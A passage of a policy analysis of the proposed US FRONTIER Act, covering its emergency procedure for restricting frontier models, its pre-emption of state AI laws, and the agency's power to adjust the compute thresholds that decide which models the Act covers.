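After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has reason to fear arbitrary decisions by officials. Other developers may share that fear, since the administration regularly stops model releases on unspecified criteria, according to ARI (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure, which would replace such informal pressure.

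That procedure is fast but hard on the developer. The Secretary could stop a model's release, training or internal use on a preliminary finding. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 more days to decide. No court could intervene before the final order except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken provisional order might last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable on a new finding. A better compromise would let the Secretary act at once but give a court power to review the order within about two weeks. Anthropic's approach gives the developer that protection by delaying the order, which is dangerous if the risk is imminent.

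### Effects on state laws

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal replacement, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Many safety advocates thought Anthropic's October draft bill fell short of that standard. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has promised to revise the text.

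The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, has also divided people over pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption was so broad that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

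The July bill limits pre-emption to three subjects and leaves states free to apply general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, since it relies on general law. But the new pre-emption clause has no end date, whereas the June draft had a three-year limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, even though the clause bars "new" obligations, which might suggest that it spares laws already in force.

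The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause is also broader than the duties the Act imposes. Those duties apply only to general-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations, while the clause restricts state rules about any AI model. States could no longer require developers of biological design models, or of efficient models below the threshold, to disclose catastrophic risks or report incidents, and the Act wouldn't require them to do so either. Congress could avoid this gap by pre-empting state duties only for the developers and models the Act covers.

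### Power to update the triggers

The numerical thresholds in these laws may soon be out of date. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California can rely on its legislature to update the law's definitions, because it passes hundreds of bills a year, but that Congress often takes years to amend a law even when most members agree. A federal agency therefore needs the power to change which models and developers the law covers.

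The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If a dangerous model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to include it. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft is even more rigid because it would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

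Without limits on an agency's power, an official might lower the thresholds to bring hundreds of small companies under a law with heavy daily fines, or threaten to do so against a company that had criticised the government. American courts have also become less willing to let agencies decide major questions under vague statutes, so a very broad power might not survive a lawsuit.

Congress could reduce these risks by setting a range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and letting the agency move the threshold within it after publishing its evidence and hearing objections. Any decrease in the threshold could expire after two years unless Congress approved it. Small companies would keep their protection if the heavier duties still depended on spending.
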